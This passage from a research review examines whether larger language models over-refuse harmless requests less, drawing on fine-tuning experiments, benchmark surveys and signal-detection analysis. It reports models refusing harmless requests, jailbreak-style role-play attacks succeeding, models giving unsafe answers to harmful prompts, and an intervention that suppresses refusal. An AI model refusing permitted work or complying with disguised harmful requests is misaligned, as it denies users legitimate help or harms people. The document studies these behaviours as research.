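The experiments so far started from base models, but developers also add safety training to models that already refuse harmful requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this with Llama chat models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took attacks that disguise a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical, selected those that had sometimes worked on the model, and trained it on safe responses to them. In a second version, they added an equal number of harmless role-play requests with helpful responses.

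The table gives percentages. The ranges cover two ways of choosing the attacks and, for harmless role-play requests, two test sets.

| Test | Model | Before | Attacks only | With harmless role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless requests refused | 3B | 5.1 | 43.5–55.1 | 13.7–19.0 |
| | 8B | 4.5 | 32.0–35.7 | 14.3–16.7 |
| Harmless role-play refused | 3B | 14.3–21.8 | 90.0–94.1 | 52.4–72.5 |
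| | 8B | 20.2–22.4 | 74.3–83.8 | 30.0–51.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 3B | 20.1 | 0.9–1.1 | 3.4–6.8 |
| | 8B | 11.5 | 2.1–3.1 | 5.1–7.9 |

Here the larger model over-refused less, the opposite of the Tulu-3 result. Lower caution may explain some of this, because attacks also succeeded against it 1 or 2 points more often after training. But its refusal rate on harmless role-play requests in the mixed version was about 20 points lower, which looks more like being better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones than a general shift towards answering.

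Averaged over the four comparisons, the counterexamples lowered refusals of harmless role-play by 37 points for the larger model and 31 for the smaller one. On plain requests they helped the smaller model more, but only because it had more room to improve, and the two models ended up about level. Gupta and colleagues chose attacks separately for each model, so the training data differed somewhat between them. The cue was the form of the request, not a single word.

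### How much the comparisons by size can support

Most of these comparisons involve two model sizes per family, and none involves more than three. The papers generally report one result per setting, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. If refusals vary between runs even half as much as BERT's HANS scores did, a single pair of models could easily show the opposite of the true effect of size.

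Models in the same family can differ in more than size. The Llama models that Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues compared come from different releases, so their pretraining differs too. The Qwen comparisons isolate size better because all the models belong to one release. Researchers also tend to use the same learning rate and number of epochs at every size, which may suit some sizes better than others.

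When models learned from ordinary refusals, the effect of size was inconsistent. Over-refusal rose with size after Tulu-3 training but fell in Gupta and colleagues' attacks-only version. In Kim and Kim's experiment, it fell by 12 to 17 points in some comparisons and stayed level or rose in others. When the data included harmless requests that look harmful, or responses that only explained the problem, larger models mostly over-refused less than smaller ones or about as much, though many of the differences were small. This is weak evidence that larger models make better use of such data. A proper test would vary the number of counterexamples at several model sizes, repeat each run, and measure harmful compliance as well. It would also include reinforcement learning, because all of the refusal experiments here used supervised fine-tuning.

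## Surveys of refusal rates across released chat models

Training experiments on open base models leave out much of what companies do to a chat model, including reinforcement learning and training on private safety data. Surveys of released models test the finished product, but they isolate the effect of size less well. The most useful comparisons are between a larger and a smaller model that one developer released at about the same time, and they measure compliance with harmful requests as well as refusals. Most surveys meet only some of these conditions.

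### The first two test sets

When Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023, they found substantial over-refusal in several leading chat models. They attributed it to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain safety-related words and phrases. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 2 did worse than a much smaller Mistral model. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the conversation, also affected refusals, but not consistently. Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball in one configuration, but in another it called these questions "not meaningful" and didn't answer them.

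People wrote XSTest's prompts by hand, which kept the set small. *OR-Bench* (2024) automated the process to produce far more prompts. It counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer exists, even for borderline questions, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. According to *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts, from which the developers took a harder subset of 1,319. Not all of them are clearly harmless, since one asks how to process large sums of money without raising suspicion.

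Zhang and colleagues tested eight later chat models and found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on a sample of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. The same models refused about 40% of the requests in FalseReject, which Zhang and colleagues built to be harder than the other two sets.

### Rankings of many models

Zhang and colleagues ranked 29 released models on the FalseReject test requests and found no consistent relation between size and refusals within the Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 families. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters complied with 78.4% of the requests, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion complied with 56.3%. The smaller model complied more often even though it was one of the four whose refusals were used to select the dataset's requests. In a separate table, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 48.1% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 refused 31.5%, so there is no steady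 trend across the intermediate sizes either.

General ability didn't predict the ranking any better. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models tested, complied with less than half of the requests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the highest compliance rate, 87.5%, but two other reasoning models, QwQ and OpenAI's o1, complied less often than the average model without reasoning training.

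Some of these differences come from how models hedge. Counting safe partial help as well raised the rates of Microsoft's Phi-4 models by 30 to 40 points and GPT-4o's by less than 15. The two Llama models stayed in the same order, with 86.6% and 74.6% on this looser measure.

A more serious problem is that the ranking excludes harmful requests, so a model with weak safeguards can rank near the top. Mistral 7B at least partially helped with 99.5% of the FalseReject requests, but in Al Hasan and Biswas's survey, a Mistral 7B model also gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

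Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models, using more than 7 million responses to four test sets. On OR-Bench, Mistral 7B had the lowest over-refusal rate (0.04%) and Airavata, an Indian model with 7 billion parameters, had the highest (40.7%). (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.26%, but its full table has lower values.) Despite its high over-refusal rate, Airavata gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both over-refusal (0.8%) and harmful compliance (0.2%).

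Across all the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost no help in predicting how it handles harmful prompts. But this result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the figures in their table give a correlation of about −0.38. This suggests a moderate trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to answer fewer harmful ones, though some models do well or badly at both, and 21 models are too few to be sure.

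The harmful compliance rates are also less certain than the over-refusal rates. Two language models graded the responses, and their over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across models, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One author checked 50 XSTest responses on which the graders disagreed, and reports agreeing with one grader in 47 cases and the other in 41. These figures can't both be right, because the author could agree with at most one grader on each response.

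### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

OR-Bench appears in three surveys, so it allows the widest comparison within model families. The next table shows how often a smaller and a larger model refused its harmless prompts, and how often they gave unsafe responses to harmful ones. Deniz and colleagues used the harder subset, which explains their higher refusal rates. Their figures are 100 minus the published scores, and those in the last column are averages over six other test sets. The "R1-distilled" models are existing models that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1.

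| Survey | Smaller → larger model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Unsafe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5, Haiku → Sonnet | 23.1 → 8.5 | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B → 405B | 3.5 → 5.3 | Not measured |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 3.7 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 4.4 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Qwen 2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0 |
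| Al Hasan and Biswas | R1-distilled, 7B → 32B | 0.3 → 0.1 | 29.7 → 15.7 |
| Deniz and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B → 14B | 22.1 → 20.8 | 10.4 → 4.5 |
| Deniz and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B → 3B | 43.0 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.3 |
| Deniz and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 2.5, 7B → 14B | 3.4 → 42.0 | 25.0 → 15.5 |

The larger model refused fewer harmless prompts in six of the eight pairs, though some differences are tiny. This is more favourable to size than the conclusion Zhang and colleagues drew from their own ranking.

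The unsafe responses help to show whether a model that refuses fewer harmless prompts has better judgement or is only less cautious. Qwen 2.5 improved with size on both measures in both surveys, as one would expect if larger models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. So did the R1-distilled models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested. But Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3.1 8B and also gave more unsafe answers, so it may simply be more permissive. In the R1-distilled pair in the last row, the larger model was more cautious on both kinds of prompt.

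Deniz and colleagues conclude from their Qwen and Llama 3.2 pairs that larger size is important for reducing over-refusal. Averaged over four test sets, where 100 is the best score, Qwen rose with size from 83.3 to 89.5 and Llama 3.2 from 81.9 to 93.8. But the two Llama 3.2 models scored the same on XSTest, and most of the larger one's advantage came from OR-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B, though larger than both, scored 90.3, below the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The R1-distilled pair also contradicts the conclusion, because its average fell with size from 89.9 to 79.4.

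Zhang and colleagues' two pairs are useful because each comes from a single release. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is the smaller model in its range. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more harmless requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all five test sets. On FalseReject, the rates were 84.3% for Haiku and 58.1% for Sonnet. This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of the more capable model, though Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether Sonnet also answered more harmful requests.

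The two Llama 3.1 models differ fifty-fold in size, but the larger one did not consistently refuse less. It refused less than the 8-billion-parameter model on three sets, with rates of 10.2% against 11.6% on PHTest, 14.7% against 21.0% on OKTest, and 42.5% against 48.1% on FalseReject. It refused more on OR-Bench and on XSTest, where the rates were 15.2% against 8.8%. From XSTest alone, greater size would appear to make over-refusal worse.

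Different surveys can get opposite results on the same test. On XSTest, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B refused more safe prompts than Llama 3.1 8B (15.6% against 8.8%), while Al Hasan and Biswas found that it refused fewer (0.7% against 3.8%). Al Hasan and Biswas's figures are probably too low. All their XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, so they seem to have divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. Correcting this would give 1.2% for the 70B model and 6.8% for the 8B model. The surveys would then be closer on the smaller model but would still disagree about which model refuses more.

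### Models of similar size

Models of about the same size can differ more in score than models of different sizes from one developer. Deniz and colleagues averaged each model's scores on four tests. Averages for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 60.1 (Fanar, an Arabic-focused model) to 91.6 (a retrained version of Llama 3.1). The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 came within a point of GPT-4o's 94.4.

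Retraining a model without changing its size can also have a large effect. The version of Qwen 2.5 14B retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 10 points lower than the original on over-refusal, while the retrained 7-billion-parameter version scored almost 7 points higher than its original. The larger Qwen scored 6 points higher than the smaller one before retraining but more than 10 points lower afterward, so the ranking of the two sizes depended on the post-training.

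Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behaviour is more similar within model families than between them, and that post-training matters more than size or architecture. The next table lists over-refusal rates in percent for three generations of Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements about demographic groups, roughly half of which are harmless.

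| Model | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 | 11.1 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Every Llama model in the table refused more than every Qwen model, which supports the claim about families. But Llama's rates varied a lot between generations. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell by two thirds from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with no change in size and almost no change in harmful compliance. The larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 2.0% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, less than any Qwen model in the table. The difference in over-refusal between families also wasn't statistically significant with three generations per family (*p* = 0.07).

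Words for groups of people seem to cause some of the over-refusal on ToxiGen. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless statements about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% overall. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it could not give a response that "may be perceived as discriminatory". The pattern is similar in CivilComments, where a mention of a group is a cue for the toxic label. But the statements about different groups also differ in other ways, so the higher rates don't prove that the group names caused the refusals.

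Developers' choices also affect which requests their models refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the FalseReject requests that GPT-4.5 refused, while other models refused more than 80% of the requests that Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3 refused. More permissive models may mostly refuse requests that nearly every developer treats as risky, while stricter models also refuse others.

### Politically sensitive requests

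Developers' policies differ especially widely on politically sensitive topics. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 3,600 prompts about such topics. Half were based on censored tweets and half on questions likely to trigger censorship in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They concluded that the number of parameters had no effect on refusals.

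| Model | Sensitive prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 |

Seven models from several developers are too few to rule out an effect of size. The two Llama chat models offer the closest comparison, and the larger one does much better. But some of the prompts are deliberately provocative, so not every refusal is a mistake.

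To separate the topic from the request, Yadav and colleagues also asked the models only whether they could answer questions about the topics in each prompt. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.9% of these questions, compared with 11.8% for the R1-distilled Llama of the same size, even though the distilled model had refused fewer of the original prompts. Post-training can therefore make a model less willing to discuss a subject even when it makes the model more willing to answer pointed requests about it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 26.7%, but this rate is based on few responses because the researchers excluded the 87% of its output that was irrelevant or nonsensical.

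They also tested whether political content itself drives refusals by removing the information that identifies a prompt as political from the models' internal representations. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo's fell from 21.0% to 9.4%. Llama's refusals seem to depend heavily on recognising a political topic, which is a broader cue than any single word. Damage to the representations might also have contributed to the fall, since the same procedure made a separate safety classifier fail completely.

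### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is the broadest survey of recent commercial models. It tested 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, on controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites of them. They had to respond with commands for the robot or refuse. The paper counts explicit refusals of harmless instructions as over-refusal, but not cases where the robot did only part of the task or asked for confirmation.

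The rewriting replaced the harmful verb in each instruction with an acceptable one, so the test doesn't directly measure how models react to alarming words. XSTest, by contrast, keeps words like "kill" and changes their meaning. The harmless versions can still mention medication, patient records or life-support machines, so models may refuse them because of the setting.

The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused less than 10%. The highest rate was 57.0%, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which nearly matched GPT-4o in Deniz and colleagues' survey. A low over-refusal rate in conversation evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

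Some of the more capable models also had high rates. The next table shows the four that Nakao and Takemoto single out.

| Model | Harmless instructions refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.3 |

Opus is larger and more capable than Sonnet, as Pro is than Flash. The more capable model over-refused more in the Claude pair but less in the Gemini pair. With 270 instructions, the 8-point difference between the Claude models is only borderline statistically significant. The Gemini comparison is uneven because the researchers switched off extended reasoning for Flash but couldn't for Pro, so only Pro could reason about the instructions before answering.

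Successive versions didn't follow a common trend either. The two Claude 4.6 models refused more harmless instructions than other Claude models in the survey, while later Gemini models refused far fewer than the 2.5 versions. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the newest Claude generation became more cautious and that Google may have changed how its models follow instructions, but they had no information about either company's training.

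Among all 72 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful instructions were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10). Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions that obeyed fewer harmful instructions generally refused more harmless ones, with strong correlations of −0.89 for seven Claude models and −0.82 for seven Gemini models. Much of the difference between these versions may therefore reflect how cautious the developer made them. Combining models from different developers can hide this trade-off, because some families do better or worse on both measures.

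Larger open models obeyed fewer harmful instructions, as did newer ones, and each effect remained when Nakao and Takemoto accounted for the other. After they accounted for both, model family explained almost none of the remaining variation. This conflicts with Al Hasan and Biswas's emphasis on families, although Nakao and Takemoto's analysis included only four families. They didn't run the same analysis for over-refusal, so their survey doesn't show whether the larger open models were also better at accepting harmless instructions.

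They did test how much the prompt can change refusals when model size is fixed. They took the 17 models that complied with harmful instructions most often and told them to be responsible and not to generate harmful content. On average, this lowered compliance with harmful instructions only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One medical model with 4 billion parameters, MedGemma, went from refusing 7.0% of the harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. Most of the other models changed only modestly, and over-refusal fell in seven of the 17.

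## What distorts comparisons of over-refusal between small and large models

An over-refusal rate depends on both how well a model recognises harm and how readily it refuses, but the hypothesis about size concerns only the first. For example, MedGemma accepted most of a set of harmless robot commands until it was instructed to be responsible, and then refused nearly all of them. The instruction made the model readier to refuse, but probably not much worse at recognising harm.

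### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory measures a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones separately from its readiness to refuse. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a higher mean. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls the distance between the two means sensitivity and writes it as *d′*. The table gives an invented example, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

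| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Over-refusal | 1 − Φ(1.5) = 6.7% | 1 − Φ(1.0) = 15.9% |
| Harmful compliance | Φ(1.5 − 2) = 30.9% | Φ(1.0 − 3) = 2.3% |

Model B distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than model A, yet it refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. If model A lowered its threshold to 0 to match model B's harmful compliance of 2.3%, it would refuse half of all harmless requests. If model B raised its threshold to 2.5 to match model A's harmful compliance of 30.9%, it would refuse only 0.6% of harmless requests.

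One can calculate the separation from the two error rates. If *z* is the inverse of Φ, the separation is *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused), which for model A is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. This assumes that harmful and harmless scores have the same spread. If they don't, one model can be better at strict thresholds and another at lax ones, and only a full curve of over-refusal against harmful compliance shows which model is better in each range.

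Released models show the same effect. Kim and Kim tested four chat models on harmless requests from XSTest and OKTest and on the harmful requests in AdvBench. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Released chat model | Over-refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 13 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 69 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 7 | 2.4 |
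| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 3 | 2.5 |

Mistral has a low over-refusal rate because it refuses few requests of any kind. When AdvBench supplies the harmful requests, Qwen, Llama and Gemma have nearly the same separation between harmful and safe requests, so their over-refusal rates of 10 to 26% mostly reflect different thresholds for refusing. The separation differs more when MaliciousInstruct replaces AdvBench, at 2.0 for Qwen, 2.7 for Llama and 2.4 for Gemma.

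Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 chat models 72 system prompts to test how far instructions alone can change threshold and separation. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, while separation changed much less and in no consistent direction. For a model with a separation of 2.4, about the average, the shift in threshold would raise over-refusal from about 4% to 7% and cut harmful compliance from about 26% to 18%.

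### Safety data and company policy

Post-training can change how models compare, as Kim and Kim found with four models. The released versions answered between 3% and 69% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. When Kim and Kim trained the four base models identically, with refusals that contained an apology and an explanation, each answered 1% or 2%. Their over-refusal rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points, but the order changed. Gemma refused the most harmless requests among the released models, but the second fewest after identical training.

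The amount of safety data has a large effect on over-refusal, and the size of that effect varies between models. An eightfold increase in apology-only examples raised over-refusal by 28 points in Llama but only 12 in Mistral. The ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer also matters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal when this ratio changes during reinforcement learning.

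Policy differences can favour either size. A developer might give its most capable model the strictest safeguards because that model could do the most damage, which would make scale seem to increase over-refusal. Some companies also run a separate classifier that blocks requests before or after the model sees them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged such blocks separately from refusals, and Gupta and Tanwisuth left empty blocked responses out of their scores. Counting blocks as refusals attributes the classifier's effect to the model, and this will also make larger models look worse if companies mainly put classifiers on their strongest models.

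### Release date, distillation and reasoning

Larger and smaller models in a survey often come from different years. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The table gives the separation they found for each model and the over-refusal rate calculated from it, assuming each model's threshold lets through 10% of harmful requests.

| Model | Year | Separation | Over-refusal at 10% harmful compliance |
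|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 2024 | 1.82 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1.79 | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 2.29 | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2024 | 2.35 | 14% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 2025 | 1.18 | 54% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 2025 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 2026 | 2.11 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 2.82 | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 3.02 | 4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2026 | 2.94 | 5% |

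Among the 2024 models, the larger ones are clearly better judges. But Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters beats both 2024 models with 70 billion or more, so a survey that set new small models against old large ones would hide any benefit of size, and the opposite pairing would exaggerate it. The two Gemma 4 models are the only pair that shares both a release and a family of base models, and there the larger one gains just 2 points. (The study also covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on 30 requests or fewer, so their scores aren't comparable with these.)

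The R1-distilled Llama is the same size as Llama 3.3 70B but has less than half its separation. Retraining on reasoning examples therefore seems to have reduced separation by more than the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters increased it. Some of this reduction may be an artefact, because Gupta and Tanwisuth cut responses off at 512 tokens, and a model that writes out long reasoning may not reach its refusal by then.

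Reasoning also changes how a model refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes an intervention on reasoning models' internal representations meant to suppress refusal. The models complied with 39 to 43% of requests under the intervention alone, and with 94% when it was combined with reasoning that favoured complying. Part of the decision to refuse is evidently made in the written reasoning, so comparing a large model that reasons with a small one that doesn't mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of size.

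In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested a better-matched pair, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model. They turned harmful requests into templates, translated the templates into up to 60 languages, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. On prompts derived from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the over-refusal rate was 10.2% for the smaller model and 5.3% for the larger.

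The larger model was also more permissive, answering 13.0% of the translated harmful prompts compared with 10.1% for the smaller one. If the smaller model had loosened its threshold enough to answer 13.0%, it would have refused about 7.8% of the harmless prompts. So roughly half of the larger model's advantage came from its looser threshold. By the same calculation, the threshold accounts for about 70% of a 4.7-point advantage on prompts from a second source, WildGuard. These figures are rough because they use rates averaged over many languages. The difference in permissiveness would not have shown up on the original English HarmBench prompts, because both models answered 8.5% of them.

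A later 8-billion-parameter version, Apertus 1.5, refused 25.1% of the harmless HarmBench-derived prompts and answered 1.9% of the translated harmful ones. Its separation is 2.7, the same as the older 70-billion-parameter model's, but its over-refusal rate is almost five times as high.

### Choosing and reusing test prompts

Some test sets contain only prompts that particular models refused, which raises the measured over-refusal of those models and of others that make similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues selected FalseReject's prompts using refusals from four models, two of which were Llama models with 1 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both refused 8.8% of XSTest, but on FalseReject the Llama model refused 48.1% and the Qwen model 22.8%. We would expect this gap if the selection raised refusal rates for the Llama family. But selection can't be the whole explanation,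 because Claude 3.5 Haiku was not among the four and refused far more of the prompts than either model.

The bias in comparisons by size depends on which models were used to select the prompts. If small models are used, the test set will contain more prompts that small models wrongly refuse, which favours large models. Chance adds to the bias, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. Jordan dealt with this by testing every model again after choosing the prompts.

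Even without a known selection effect, the choice of test set can change how models rank. Of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on five sets, Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest refusal rate on XSTest and the lowest on PHTest. The rank correlation between two test sets, calculated from their results, ranges from 0.24 (XSTest and PHTest) to 0.93 (OR-Bench and FalseReject).

Public test sets can also leak into later training, which favours newer models of any size and may favour larger ones if they memorise more. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) took 25 training prompts from each of four test sets, including XSTest and PHTest, and then tested on the remaining prompts. Zhang and colleagues built their prompts partly from people, places and ideas mentioned in XSTest and OR-Bench.

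FalseReject's training results give a rough idea of how much familiarity with similar prompts can add to a model's score. Adding FalseReject examples to the Tulu-3 mixture raised the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 8B answered at least partly by 41 points on FalseReject's own test, but by 20 points on OR-Bench's hard subset. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gains were 34 and 24 points. Differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap between the two tests. On older test sets, Jordan found that 2026 models refuse so few prompts that little room remains for differences between models.

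### Answering because the model misses the danger

A model may refuse few harmless requests because it can't tell when a request sounds dangerous. In the extreme case, its danger scores have the same normal distribution for harmless and harmful requests. If it refuses only requests that score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, it will refuse 2.3% of harmless requests and answer 97.7% of harmful ones. This makes weak models, which are usually the small ones, look better than they are, and a test made only of harmless prompts can't detect the problem.

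A model can detect that a prompt is harmful and still answer it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined harmful prompts, many in languages with little training data, that three models still answered after an intervention meant to make the models refuse. A classifier had flagged the prompt as harmful in 67.8% of these cases for Qwen, 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. The failures to refuse thus had different causes in different models, and those causes can't be identified from an over-refusal rate.

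In the same study, the judge's instructions were to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals unless they clearly refused. Under that rule, a small model that produces nonsense is counted as answering, whereas a judge that required a useful answer would count the nonsense as a failure.

### Judges and partial answers

The simplest refusal judges look for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes responses that these judges can miss, in which a model gives general information of no practical use without saying that it is declining. A keyword judge therefore counts fewer refusals from models that withhold help this way than from models that apologise.

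Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem, but the results still depend on what counts as an answer. Kim and Kim scored one set of responses to OKTest in several ways. The share counted as answers was 60% under their strict criteria, 75% under their lenient criteria, and 68% with WildGuard, a published classifier, while people counted 58%. The 15-point gap between the strict and lenient criteria is larger than any difference between model sizes in their experiment with apologies and explanations.

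Changing the judge also affects some models more than others. When GPT-5.1 replaced the original judge in that experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B's over-refusal rate rose from 53% to 60%, which took it from well below Llama's rate to level with it. The other three models' rates changed by one percentage point or less.

Judges' ratings differ even more for harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas got almost the same over-refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen with their two judges (8.6% and 8.7%), but harmful compliance was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. This difference changes the estimated separation by about 0.8, which is more than the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in Gupta and Tanwisuth's results.

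Partial answers also distort scores on harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as refusals, so a model that answered a harmful request with safe alternatives got no credit for recognising the harm. Their judge also identified only 5 of the 27 such responses that a human rater found. Models trained to redirect users will therefore seem worse at recognising harm than they are.

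### Disagreement over which prompts are harmless

Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages to check their labels. The experts accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. A model that refused exactly the prompts the experts considered harmful would get an over-refusal rate of 35%.

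When a subtly dangerous prompt is mislabelled as safe, a model that notices the danger and refuses is counted as over-refusing. If larger models notice more of these dangers, they look worse than they are. Neuwinger and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring over-refusal only on prompts they consider safe to answer in full, leaving out those where a good answer would have to withhold something. The experts' objections suggest that people also need to check the prompts.

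### A comparison that would isolate size

Researchers would need one family of base models in at least four sizes, all pretrained on the same text. Each size would get the same post-training, repeated several times to measure chance variation. Researchers would vary the share of harmless prompts with alarming words in the safety data, perhaps using 0%, 1% and 5%, because the theory predicts that larger models gain little without such prompts. Some alarming words should appear only in harmful training prompts. Harmless test prompts with those words would then show whether a model had learned to judge intent or only which words are safe.

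The test would use new matched pairs of prompts, in the style of XSTest, that share an alarming word and differ in one other word. Neuwinger and colleagues' templates produce pairs with little effort, but they replace the harmful phrase itself, so in many pairs a model could tell the safe prompt from the harmful one by that phrase alone. People would check every label, and the same judge would score every model with its size hidden.

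Researchers could compare over-refusal when each model complies with the same share of harmful requests. They could ask each question many times and use the share of refusals as the model's score for that question. They could set each model's cut-off so that it lets through, say, 10% of the harmful requests, and plot over-refusal against harmful compliance across all cut-offs to see whether the result depends on the rate chosen.

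No study covered here meets all these conditions. The FalseReject training experiment added counterexamples for models of more than one size, but its scoring rewarded hedged answers to every prompt. Kim and Kim come closest to identical post-training, using base models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't vary the share of harmless prompts with alarming words.

The models trained on apologies with explanations happen to comply with harmful requests at similar rates. Both Llama models answered 2% of AdvBench prompts, and the larger one's over-refusal rate was 12 points lower. Qwen's over-refusal rate hardly changed with size, but the largest model answered 1% of AdvBench prompts and the other two answered 2%.

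With rates this close to zero, small differences matter a lot. Under the normal model, loosening the largest Qwen's threshold until it answered 2% would lower its over-refusal from 51% to about 40%. Rounding alone could hide a difference of about 8 points between two models that both show 2%. The results are therefore compatible with size clearly helping in both families, but also with it helping slightly in Llama and not at all in Qwen.
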